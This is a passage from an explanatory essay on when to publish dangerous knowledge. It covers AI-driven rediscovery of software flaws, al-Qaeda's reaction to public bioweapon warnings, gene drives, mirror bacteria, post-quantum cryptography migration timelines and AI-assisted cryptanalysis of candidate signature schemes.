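This is one case at one unnamed company, and a missing check on a payment message is a fairly easy flaw to find. But Linux maintainers describe the same pattern in code that experts have examined for decades. Willy Tarreau, whom Willison quotes, said that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week to five to ten a day. He said that most were now correct and that duplicates arrived every day, which had never happened before. Red Hat engineer Clemens Lang (2026) reported that independent groups using AI were finding the same flaws while embargoes were still running.

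In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, blamed the "enormous duplication" in bug reports on different people running the same tools, according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. The kernel's new documentation, which Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes, says that several researchers often report the same AI-discovered bug on the same day. The maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with AI as already public. Attackers can run the same tools, so it hardly matters to a publisher whether ten people running one tool have made ten discoveries or only one.

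However, a contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) had sent about a dozen reports to one major project without hearing of a duplicate. This is weak evidence that duplicates are rare, because even at Chrome's old duplicate rate of 10.8%, a dozen reports would contain none about a quarter of the time. The contributor's better point was that a duplicate is a useful signal of which flaw to fix first.

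These are anecdotes from people who handle reports. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *HoF-Bench*. They took 95 real flaws that their company, AISLE, had found with its AI system, and tested whether cheaper AI models could find them again. They ran ten small models four times each on the vulnerable code and gave credit only when a model identified the same cause, route and effect. The best model found 65 of the flaws, and all ten together found 85. Three inexpensive models found 70 in twelve runs altogether, for a total of $66.

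The test overstates what the models could do unaided, because Simecek and colleagues told them which files to examine. An attacker searching a whole project wouldn't know where to look unless a publication revealed it. The result is therefore a good measure of how much a hint helps. Once people know which part of a program is weak, finding the flaw may cost less than a restaurant meal for two. The models also produced between three and four reports for every flaw they rediscovered, so an attacker would have had to sort through them.

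Some flaws were much harder to find than others. With some background on the code, every model found 21 of the flaws, and no model found 11 others. Most of the 21 were in web applications, while nine of the 11 were in C, which much basic infrastructure is written in. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) describes a similar split in how consistently individual models find flaws. When a model found a flaw that the security firm Snyk's conventional scanner also reports, it found that flaw in all five repeated scans 85% of the time. Of the models' other reports, 14% appeared in all five scans and nearly half appeared in one.

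Many of those one-off reports may have been false. But if a flaw is real, repeated scans can find it even when most scans miss it. If a model has a one-in-five chance of detecting the flaw in each scan, ten independent scans have an 89% chance of detecting it at least once, and a popular project may get far more than ten.

Nobody has yet updated the 2017 count. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 300,000 public records of software flaws and still cited RAND's 5.7% as an estimate of rediscovery. It found that the number of people credited with a flaw rose from 3,987 in the first ten months of 2025 to 10,326 in the same months of 2026, and that 70% of the credits went to people with no earlier credit. More searchers should lead to more rediscovery, and open-weight models that trail the best by months keep adding searchers. Yet the paper found no noticeable change in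 the time from disclosure to attack. The 2017 rates are probably much too low for flaws that AI tools find readily, but nobody can yet say by how much, or how many of the new finders are hostile.

### When the danger is attention

Counting duplicates helps with flaws that people are already looking for, but it helps much less when the risk is that a warning gives somebody the idea for an attack.

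The best-known evidence for that risk comes from two computers that Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan. The seller said they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. The files included a message dated 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, who had been reading a book on biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that despite the danger of such weapons, his side had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them", because the enemy kept worrying aloud about how easily people could make them. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa'ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces much of the message.

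Al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of a television broadcast from November 1997, in which William Cohen, the American defence secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city. A photograph of Cohen with the bag was reportedly also found in Afghanistan. Al-Zawahiri also noted from his reading that these weapons were very difficult to defend against. He took this as a reason to pursue them, though a Western author would have meant it as a reason to prepare.

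One message is not enough evidence to conclude that Western alarm caused the programme. George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, traced al-Qaeda's interest to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Osama bin Laden had called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998, and Harmouch (2026) describes this as a long-standing ambition of the group's leaders. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* suggests that they may have turned to biology because their nuclear efforts were making no progress. Perhaps the alarm directed an existing ambition towards one kind of weapon.

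Al-Zawahiri was also trying to persuade a colleague, and an enemy's fear of a weapon is a good argument for it whether or not his account of events is accurate. So the message is solid evidence that a terrorist leader noticed public warnings and used them to make his case, but it doesn't show that he would have overlooked biological weapons without them.

The lesson is also limited, because attention gave al-Qaeda a goal and some reading matter but not the skills. Al-Qaeda started the programme in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist failed to obtain a dangerous strain, al-Zawahiri dismissed him, and the invasion forced his successor to abandon the laboratory. A warning is therefore most dangerous when the people it might inspire lack only the idea, and Cohen's audience had been hearing that everything else was easy.

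### Gene drives, a new toxin and mirror bacteria

Biologists have faced this choice several times with dangers that did not exist yet or seemed to have no remedy. They made different choices in 2013, 2014 and 2024.

The most open decision concerned gene drives. A gene normally passes to half of an organism's offspring, but a gene drive copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it. It can therefore spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the animals. Kevin Esvelt, then at Harvard, realised that the gene-editing tool CRISPR should make such drives practical in many species. In July 2014 he, Andrea Smidler, Flaminia Catteruccia and George Church described the idea in the journal *eLife*, before anyone had built a CRISPR drive. Several of them also wrote a companion article in *Science* with policy specialists on how to regulate gene drives.

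The researchers made this decision themselves, after discussing it with people outside their field. Esvelt worried more about an accident than a weapon. Laboratories everywhere already had CRISPR, and one escaped animal could in principle alter a whole species. He thought a drive would make a poor weapon because it spreads over generations, anyone who sequences the organism's DNA can detect it, and a second drive can overwrite it. The paper proposed overwriting as one safeguard, along with others such as splitting the drive into parts that cannot spread on their own and working only where escaped animals would find no mates.

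Eight months later Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier, at the University of California, San Diego, reported a working CRISPR drive in fruit flies that was passed to about 97% of offspring. They presented it mainly as a quick way to produce mutant flies. This supports Esvelt's reasoning, since it suggests that biologists could have built a drive while pursuing an ordinary research goal, but it doesn't prove it, because the 2014 paper was already public. In August 2015 researchers from the main groups, including Esvelt, Gantz and Bier, jointly recommended safeguards for laboratory work.

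Publication also exposed weaknesses in the original proposals. In 2017 Michael Vella and colleagues modelled drives meant to undo other drives and found that the two could persist together instead of restoring the wild population. The same year, Esvelt said he had been wrong to suggest self-spreading drives for conservation, because they were likely to invade populations far beyond the target. He recognised the mistake before it could do ecological harm, since even ten years after the paper nobody had released an engineered gene drive into the wild.

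In October 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, of the California Department of Public Health, reported that bacteria from a sick infant seemed to make an eighth type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. In their tests the available antitoxins did not neutralise it. After consulting several federal agencies, they decided to publish the discovery but withhold the gene's sequence until an effective antitoxin existed. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed to waive its usual requirement to release such data.

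Given what the researchers knew, it was sensible to report the toxin but withhold its sequence. Doctors learned that the toxin existed, and few of them needed the sequence, which was kept from anyone hoping to make the toxin. The researchers also tied the sequence's release to an event, which is better than withholding it indefinitely.

But in 2015 Susan Maslanka and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types, and that a standard antitoxin neutralised it. For about twenty months, the public record had described the toxin as untreatable. Specialists without the sequence or the bacteria could not check the claim, so secrecy probably prolonged the false alarm. It would have been better for a second laboratory to test the existing antitoxins in confidence before anyone announced that none of them worked. The announcement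 would also have unintentionally misled any attackers who noticed it.

On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, along with a technical report of some 300 pages. They had no method to withhold and no defence to offer. Besides evading immune systems, such bacteria might be indigestible to their natural predators. The group considered possible countermeasures and judged that they would probably not be enough. It asked researchers not to create the bacteria and funders not to pay for the work, unless someone could show that the bacteria would be safe.

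This warning resembles the kind of alarm al-Zawahiri described, including the statement that defence would be difficult, but a malicious reader could do less with it. Mirror bacteria would need at least a decade of advances and a great deal of money, whereas Western officials had described germ weapons as easy to make. Some of the people most likely to create mirror bacteria had also joined the warning, including Kate Adamala, who had held a grant to work towards mirror cells and gave the project up.

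The response so far has mostly come from institutions. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which lines of research should stop, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. Ting Zhu, who builds mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, objected in *Nature* that a living mirror cell was still a long way off and that broad restrictions could block useful medical research. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists listed mirror life among its reasons for moving its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight. That publicized the danger far beyond the people who could prevent it. The case for telling a general audience is weaker, because general readers can do nothing about mirror bacteria except support rules against them.

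It is too early to say that the warning worked. Nobody was close to making the bacteria in 2024, so their absence in 2026 is not evidence that it did.

### Questions to settle before publishing

These cases suggest some checks that a publisher can make in days or weeks:

- What could an outsider work out from the title alone? Give a trusted specialist the announcement without the paper and ask for a best guess at the method. If the guess is right, withholding the method will protect very little.
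- For software, can cheap AI models find the flaw? Run several of them, repeatedly, first on the whole project and then with a hint about where to look. The difference between the two results is roughly what the hint would give away. A hit means that others can find the flaw, but a miss is weak reassurance, given the 11 flaws that ten models missed and AISLE's system had found.
- Has anybody else reported the same thing? A duplicate is the most direct evidence available, and a good reason to speed up the fix and shorten the embargo.
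- Who lacks only the idea? If they could act on it within weeks, tell the defenders privately first. If it would take them ten years, a public warning costs much less.
- Has someone independent confirmed that existing defences fail?
- Can the people who hear the warning do anything about it? If only forty laboratories can, write to the forty laboratories.

For biology, the publisher should ask only a few trusted people what attackers would learn, and should not put the question to commercial AI services, because a test that spreads the hazard defeats its purpose.

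The answers will remain estimates, because attackers rarely say what they read. Historians can read al-Zawahiri's message only because somebody sold a reporter the computers that held it. Captured papers also come from groups that lost, and a more careful group might leave none. Software defenders can watch for attacks on decoy machines, but the timing of an attack seldom shows what prompted it. Whoever tried to exploit the PHP flaws before the official patches may have found them independently, heard a rumour or had a leaked copy of the fix, and the traffic would have looked much the same in each case.

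## Deciding when to start: the move to post-quantum cryptography

The method for breaking encryption with a quantum computer has been public since 1994, so defenders can assume attackers know it. Their difficulty is deciding when to replace encryption that still works, since nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can break it. Secrets are exposed if they start late, but starting early means spending money they might have saved and installing newer, less familiar software.

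### What Shor's algorithm breaks

Public-key cryptography lets computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key and lets anyone check a digital signature. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the most widely used systems, the calculation is multiplying two large prime numbers. At the common key length of 2,048 bits, recovering the primes from their product would take an ordinary computer about 2¹¹² operations, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a related problem, the discrete logarithm. It is easy to add a point on a curve to itself n times, but very hard to work out n from the starting point and the result.

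In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break both systems, as Alice & Bob's *Our estimate for factoring RSA-2048 with cat qubits* (2026) recounts. His method factors a number N using the remainders left when successive powers of another number, a, are divided by N. These remainders eventually repeat. If they repeat every r steps and r is even, then a^(r/2) − 1 and a^(r/2) + 1 usually each share a factor with N. For example, if N is 15 and a is 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, so r is 4 and a^(r/2) is 7², or 49. Subtracting 1 gives 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and adding 1 gives 50, which shares the factor 5.

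For a 2,048-bit number, r is far too large to find by working through the powers. A quantum computer can hold many powers in superposition and apply a Fourier transform, which cancels out most wrong answers so that a measurement reveals r. Discrete logarithms contain a similar hidden repetition. Quantum attacks do much less damage to ciphers such as AES, which encrypt messages once two computers share a key. Defenders therefore mainly have to replace the methods computers use to agree on keys and to create digital signatures.

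Shor published his algorithm at an academic conference. No machine could run it, so publication put nobody in immediate danger, and cryptographers could begin looking for replacements for the encryption it would break. The drawback was that publication gave every intelligence agency a reason to want a quantum computer. But an agency that read the paper still faced decades of engineering, and keeping the result secret would have worked only until another mathematician found it.

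### Recorded traffic and Mosca's inequality

An eavesdropper can copy encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a capable quantum computer exists. The copy includes the exchange in which the two computers agreed on a key, and Shor's algorithm would recover that key, which decrypts the rest. Switching to better encryption later doesn't protect traffic that has already been copied. The White House's 2026 executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* gives this risk as one of its reasons for replacing federal encryption.

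The cryptographer Michele Mosca reduced the problem to three lengths of time. Let x be how long data must stay secret, y how long the migration to new encryption takes, and z how long it will be until a capable machine exists. There is trouble if

x + y > z.

Suppose x is 10 years, y is 6 and z is 8. The organisation sends its last message under the old system in year 6, and that message must stay secret until year 16. The machine arrives in year 8, so the message is exposed for eight years. A message sent today is exposed for two years. Even an instant migration would come too late for some of the messages sent during the past two years. To avoid any exposure, the organisation would have had to start migrating eight years ago.

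Starting late is still better than waiting. If the organisation can move its ten-year secrets first and finish them in one year, the worst exposure falls from eight years to three. Coker (2026) reports in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal cryptographic standards, also wants agencies to prioritise data that is especially sensitive or must stay secret for a long time.

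For signatures, x is usually 0. An attacker gains nothing by recording today's logins, because a forged login works only while websites still accept the old signatures. With y = 6 and z = 8, the organisation can wait two years before it starts. Old documents are an exception, because a forger with a quantum computer could backdate a deed. Their owners need to add a post-quantum signature or a trusted timestamp before such a computer exists.

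Equipment can also make y much longer than it would be for a software project. A car may accept any update signed with a key that its maker built into a chip. If nobody can change that key, the migration lasts as long as the car does.

The latest safe starting year is the year the machine arrives, minus x, minus y. The durations below are illustrative.

| What needs protecting | x (years) | y (years) | Latest start if the machine arrives in 2032 | Latest start if it arrives in 2042 |
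|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website logins | 0 | 3 | 2029 | 2039 |
| Cars with a built-in update key | 0 | 15 | 2017 | 2027 |
| Business plans | 10 | 6 | 2016 | 2026 |
| Medical records | 30 | 6 | 1996 | 2006 |

If a quantum computer that can break today's public-key encryption arrives in 2032, hospitals should have started moving to post-quantum cryptography in 1996, two years after Shor's discovery and 28 years before NIST published its first post-quantum standards. Medical records must stay secret for much longer than logins, so a warning that seems far too early for logins can already be late for the records.

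Planners can find x, how long their data must stay secret, in their own policies. They can be much less certain of y, how long migration will take, and z, how long until a quantum computer can break current encryption. NIST estimates that adoption across all deployed technology could take 10 to 20 years, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). The same article mentions forecasts for z of five to seven years and another, by the cryptographer Adam Back, of 20 to 40. Planners would do better to choose a date early enough that such a computer has only a small chance of arriving before it than to split the difference, because an organisation can absorb the cost of starting early but can't take back exposed secrets. The more damaging the secrets, the smaller that chance should be.

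### How large a machine the attack needs

Estimates of z depend partly on how large a computer Shor's algorithm requires, and that requirement has fallen sharply. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so engineers combine many of them into one error-corrected logical qubit. Researchers can lower the estimated number of physical qubits needed by improving the algorithm or the error correction, or by assuming better hardware.

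A 2019 estimate put the number of physical qubits needed to break 2,048-bit RSA at about 20 million. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google, who had co-written that estimate, reduced it to less than a million. He again assumed a flat grid of qubits in which each interacts only with its neighbours and about one operation in a thousand goes wrong. The reduction therefore came entirely from better arithmetic and error correction, though the attack would take days instead of hours.

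Elliptic curves are easier for a quantum computer to break than RSA because their keys are shorter. *Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026) estimates that breaking them takes about as many qubits as breaking RSA but about a tenth as many of the resource-intensive operations called Toffoli gates, 100 million against a billion. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) finds that between 2017 and 2026 the estimated number of logical qubits needed fell by roughly half and the number of Toffoli gates fell more than a thousandfold, with no change in hardware.

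The 2026 figures come from *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), the Google paper behind Babbush and Neven's announcement. It describes an attack that needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and would take minutes. By October, a design for one building block of the attack used only 893 logical qubits and stayed within Google's limit on gates, according to Ivezic's *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (2026).

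Other teams reached much lower totals by assuming different machines. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) assumes qubits designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error. The quantum-computer maker IonQ based its estimate on trapped ions. Researchers at Oratomic assumed neutral atoms, which a machine can rearrange during the calculation, as akmaier describes in *The Countdown Clock Shrinks*.

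| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time | Assumed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 estimate | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week | Flat grid |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit curve | under 500,000 | minutes | Flat grid |
| Pinnacle, 2026 | RSA-2048 | under 100,000 | nearly a month | Each qubit linked to ten others |
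| Oratomic, 2026 | 256-bit curve | 26,000 | a few days | Neutral atoms |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits |
| IonQ | 256-bit curve | 20,000 | under 26 days | Trapped ions |

The table's estimates, which range from 20 million to 20,000, assume different kinds of hardware, so they don't show a steady fall. Babbush and colleagues point out that the Pinnacle design needs connections that are hard to build and an error-correcting code that nobody has simulated extensively. A smaller machine of that kind could be harder to make than a larger, simpler one. Alice & Bob and IonQ also build the kinds of hardware that their own estimates favour. Gidney's flat-grid estimate assumes that every qubit works, as Ivezic notes in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* (2026), so a real chip with defective qubits would need more.

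Existing quantum computers are much smaller. In June 2026, *Quantum Horizon* reported that the leading machines had about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and that demonstrations had reached no more than about a hundred logical qubits. In November, *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* put the number of physical qubits between hundreds and a few thousand. With qubits on a flat grid, an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography would still need a machine at least a hundred times larger, with error rates low enough to keep it running.

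Quantum hardware takes years to build, and its makers usually announce their progress, but a new algorithm can suddenly reduce how much hardware is needed to break current encryption. Cloudflare (2026), which carries traffic for many websites, cited AI-accelerated research when it brought its own migration deadline forward in December.

### Deadlines and adoption

NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, after an open design competition. Its final timetable, published in October 2026, deprecates quantum-vulnerable systems after 2030, meaning organisations may still use them at their own risk, and disallows them after 2035. The 2024 draft deprecated only the weaker key sizes in 2030, but the final version covers RSA and elliptic curves at every approved size (Ivezic 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*).

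Under the White House order, the most sensitive federal systems must use post-quantum methods for key agreement by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this is four to five years earlier than the previous government-wide target of 2035. Coker lists milestones between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems in Canada, Australia, Japan and Britain. Google and Microsoft are aiming for 2029, and Cloudflare has moved its target from 2029 to 2027.

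These dates are tight by NIST's own estimate that migration takes 10 to 20 years. Counting from the 2024 standards, it would finish between 2034 and 2044, so the 2035 limit can be met only if almost everyone migrates at close to the fastest pace NIST thinks likely.

Web traffic has moved fastest. Post-quantum encryption protected 29% of human web traffic on Cloudflare's network at the start of 2025 (InfoQ, 2025) and 73% by December 2026 (GeekRadar, *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next*, 2026). With automated traffic included, the figure was 57% of requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 32% a year earlier (TechnologyChecker, *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026*, 2026).

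These figures describe only the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare. Cloudflare often makes a second connection to the website's own server, which may still use the old method, as GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) explains. An eavesdropper on that connection could still record traffic worth keeping to decrypt later.

Certificates, which prove a website's identity, have barely begun to change. Even the 73% of connections whose key agreement is protected still rely on classical certificates, and Cloudflare hopes to be ready to issue a new kind by the end of March 2027. Protecting key agreement first was right, because attackers can record today's traffic and decrypt it later, but can't yet forge a certificate. But if a quantum computer able to forge certificates arrived in five years, a six-year migration started today would finish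 a year too late.

Devices are harder to count because no network company sees most of them. One obstacle to moving them is the size of the new keys and signatures. NIST's Regenscheid (2026) gives 2,420 bytes for a signature under one of the new standards, versus 384 for RSA at a similar strength, and expects the increase to cause difficulty for GPS and for messages between vehicles. According to Cloudflare, links between company networks also lagged behind the web for years, because different makers' equipment had to work together and some of it was specialised hardware.

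Some blockchains already have experimental post-quantum versions, according to Babbush and Neven. But nobody can order all the users of a cryptocurrency to update, and many coins belong to people who have lost their keys or died. A quantum computer that can break a key in minutes could steal a payment while the payment awaits confirmation, whereas one that needs days could only steal coins whose public keys are already visible. Because the owners of abandoned coins can't move them, Babbush and colleagues discuss laws to govern the recovery or destruction of those coins.

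### What early publication achieved

Because Shor published early, cryptographers had thirty years to design replacements and study them in public before anyone needed them. Early publication did much less to get those replacements installed. Most of the growth in web traffic protected by post-quantum cryptography came after the start of 2025, more than thirty years after he published.

Part of the delay was reasonable. Until there were standards, a company that switched early risked choosing a method that nobody else supported, since both ends of a connection have to use the same one. Once standards existed, the web moved quickly because a few browser makers and network companies could change both ends for millions of people. Hospitals, carmakers and government departments can't rely on a few companies to make the change for them.

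The rest of the delay is harder to excuse. According to EconoTimes, the US Government Accountability Office reported in October 2026 that none of 24 federal agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory practices it reviewed. The office found gaps in expertise, funding, testing plans and lists of where the agencies use cryptography. An agency could have made such a list years before the standards were ready, which would have shortened y at little cost.

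Organisations seem to have responded more to news that the danger was closer than to the original warning. Cloudflare (2026) set its 2029 target in April 2026, after several advances in quantum computing. SecurityWeek's *Google Slashes Quantum Resource Requirements for Breaking Cryptocurrency Encryption* reports that Google had set its own 2029 target in late March, days before it published the elliptic-curve estimate. Organisations evidently respond more readily to a date than to a possibility, so anyone who publishes a defence early should also publish an estimate of when people will need it, and revise that estimate as the evidence changes.

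Some people would still rather wait, because migrating early means paying to replace some hardware before it wears out and using new code that programmers have had less time to check for bugs. The new keys and signatures also take up more space, and the mathematics is newer. Late in 2026 Anthropic published new results on lattice problems, the basis of most of the new standards. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) concluded that attacks based on these results would need quantum computers that don't exist and would run for longer than the life of the galaxy. Cryptographers can't rule out that future results will lead to practical attacks.

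Organisations can reduce the risk that a new cryptographic method is mathematically flawed by using a hybrid, which combines it with an old method so that an attacker has to break both. NIST warns that hybrids add complexity, cost and security risks. A hybrid also does not protect against a programming error that lets an attacker take over the machine.

These drawbacks are a good reason to delay when x is small and the system is easy to update. An online shop can wait to replace its login signatures until the software is mature, provided it knows how long the change will take. But they are a poor reason to delay protecting medical records or diplomatic messages, because an eavesdropper can store more of them every month. For equipment that lasts fifteen years, the cheapest time to change is usually the next purchase, when the buyer can insist on post-quantum signatures, or at least on a key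 the maker can replace later.

Publishing the remedy was unusually safe, because knowing how a post-quantum cipher works doesn't help anyone build a quantum computer. In the rollout calculation, publication doesn't change the chance of attack, so q equals p and any head start makes publishing the better choice. At most, an eavesdropper could use a migration timetable to decide which traffic to record before the old encryption disappears.

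Whoever builds a quantum computer can use the improved algorithms in papers that reduce the number of qubits needed to break current encryption, so Google withheld its circuits. Publishing the post-quantum ciphers did not require this caution, although anyone who wants to break them can study the designs for as long as they like.

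## Choosing a defence that still works once attackers know it

Cryptographers can publish a cipher because they design it assuming the attacker already has a copy. August Kerckhoffs argued for this in an 1883 article on military cryptography. The encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* states that security must lie only in the choice of keys, and that designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public.

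Many people build and maintain a cipher, and every device that uses it contains a copy, so attackers eventually learn how it works. Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* points out that keeping a small key secret is far more manageable than keeping the whole design secret. If a thief copies a key, its owner can choose another in seconds, but a design that depends on secrecy has to be replaced on every machine once it leaks. Even a small key can be too hard to guess. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and an attacker who tried a trillion of them every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

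Kerckhoffs's principle is that designers should assume attackers know how a system works, but it doesn't require them to publish the design. An army can keep a cipher secret even if the cipher would remain secure once exposed. Publishing lets strangers scrutinise the design, and it adds little risk if the design meets the principle. In 2012 Cloudflare described in detail how it stored its customers' passwords, which surprised some readers. It replied in *A note about Kerckhoff's Principle* (2012) that a system is secure only if its owner can safely share the details.

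### Which defences survive being studied

An installed patch meets the principle because studying it doesn't reveal how to attack machines that have it, though it may reveal how to attack those that don't. Random inspection also meets it. A customs office can announce that it opens one container in ten, and smugglers still can't tell which ones as long as the random selection stays secret, like a cryptographic key.

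Spam filters, virus signatures, forgery detectors and the lists that DNA companies screen orders against all draw a line between what passes and what doesn't. An attacker who knows where the line is can stay on the side that passes, and publishing the whole detector leaves nothing secret to stop him.

Some detectors remain useful even when attackers know how they work, because attackers have to give something up to evade them. Everyone knows that an airport metal detector reacts to metal, so an attacker has to find a non-metal weapon, which is rarer and usually worse. By contrast, someone who changes a few bytes of a virus to avoid a signature gives up nothing. Before publishing a detector, its makers should therefore find out what an attacker would have to give up to evade it.

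### NIST's open competition

NIST chose its post-quantum standards by inviting the public to break the candidates. It called for submissions in December 2016, required complete specifications, and then published them. Researchers submitted 82 schemes.

| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | First round opens | 69 complete entries |
| January 2019 | Second round opens | 26 remain |
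| July 2020 | Third round opens | 15 remain, seven of them finalists |
| July 2022 | NIST makes its first choices | 4 chosen, 4 others kept under study |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes standards | 3 standards |
| March 2025 | NIST picks a second method of key agreement | HQC |

NIST (2024) published ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and two signature schemes, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. HQC relies on error-correcting codes instead, so it would still be usable if somebody broke the lattice schemes. HQC was still unfinished in December 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026).

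Two well-regarded candidates were broken in 2022. The first was Rainbow, a signature scheme that was one of the seven finalists. A Rainbow signer uses a secret shortcut to solve a large system of quadratic equations, which is much harder to solve without it. In February, Ward Beullens, then at IBM Research in Zurich, published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. His attack recovered the secret key in 53 hours on average for the lowest security level in Rainbow's second-round submission.

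That summer, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke SIKE, a key agreement method based on isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves. NIST had kept SIKE for a fourth round of study less than a month earlier. Castryck and Decru showed that an attacker could recover the secret using extra points that each side published along with its curve. Their attack used a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997. It broke the smallest proposed version of SIKE in about 62 minutes on a single processor core, with no quantum computer.

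These failures did little harm because hardly anyone depended on the schemes. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but they combined it with an elliptic-curve method, so breaking SIKE alone did not expose the messages. If the same attack had come after ten years of use, companies would have had to replace SIKE everywhere, and eavesdroppers could have read whatever they had recorded. NIST also had other candidates, so it could drop both schemes without starting again.

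The timing was partly luck, though, because Rainbow had been public for about 17 years when it was broken, and the idea behind SIKE for 11. Surviving several years of public attack is good evidence that a scheme is secure, but it isn't proof. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who had entered schemes of his own, counted in 2023 that roughly half of the 69 original entries, and about a third of those NIST had picked for the second round, had turned out weaker than required, at least in their smallest version.

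### AI joins the attackers

In September 2022, NIST opened another competition, for signature schemes that would reduce its reliance on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes keys smaller and calculations faster. The second-round candidates faced 18 months of public attack, according to Quantum Computing Report's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Digital Signature Candidates to Third Evaluation Round*. During that round, Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, encouraged people on NIST's behalf to break the candidates and look for errors in their proofs. In May 2026, NIST (2026) advanced nine schemes to a third round, including HAWK, which was unusually compact.

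Two months later Anthropic published an attack on HAWK. One of its researchers, who was not an expert in lattice cryptography, had worked with the AI model Claude Mythos Preview for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Earlier papers had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would permit an attack, but not whether anyone could find such a symmetry. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model found one, which reduced the expected work needed to break HAWK-256 from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

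HAWK-256 is a small version of HAWK that its designers provided for attackers to practise on. Breaking it took 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). Breaking the versions meant for real use is still impractical, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, and its compactness was the main reason to want it. Matthew Green thinks NIST is now very unlikely to standardise it, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) on his blog, Cryptography Engineering.

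Green found it more worrying that the attack needed no new mathematics. It combined tools that specialists already knew, but nobody had put them together during two years of expert review. Few people have ever been able to do this work, so some public schemes have survived partly because few people tried to break them. AI models can supply much of the missing effort. On the CryptanalysisBench tests, described in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), models also found an error in the published security proof of KINDI, an entry in NIST's first competition.

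Anthropic gave HAWK's designers the attack in June and posted it to NIST's public mailing list when it published in July. A short embargo was enough because nobody was using HAWK. Anyone designing a new scheme should expect attackers to be able to spend $100,000 trying to break it, and would do well to spend a similar amount attacking it first.

The lattice results that Anthropic published on 1 December bear on the standards themselves. An unreleased model had found a new quantum attack on structured lattices. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that most practical attacks ignore the extra structure, but the new one exploits it. As the size n of each structured component grows, the attack's running time rises roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, far more slowly than the exponential growth cryptographers had expected.

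ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding components, which makes the attack require much more computation. Anthropic had shared its results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November, and two weeks later they published the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of either standard. The most computationally demanding part of Shor's attack on elliptic curves needs about 2²⁷.

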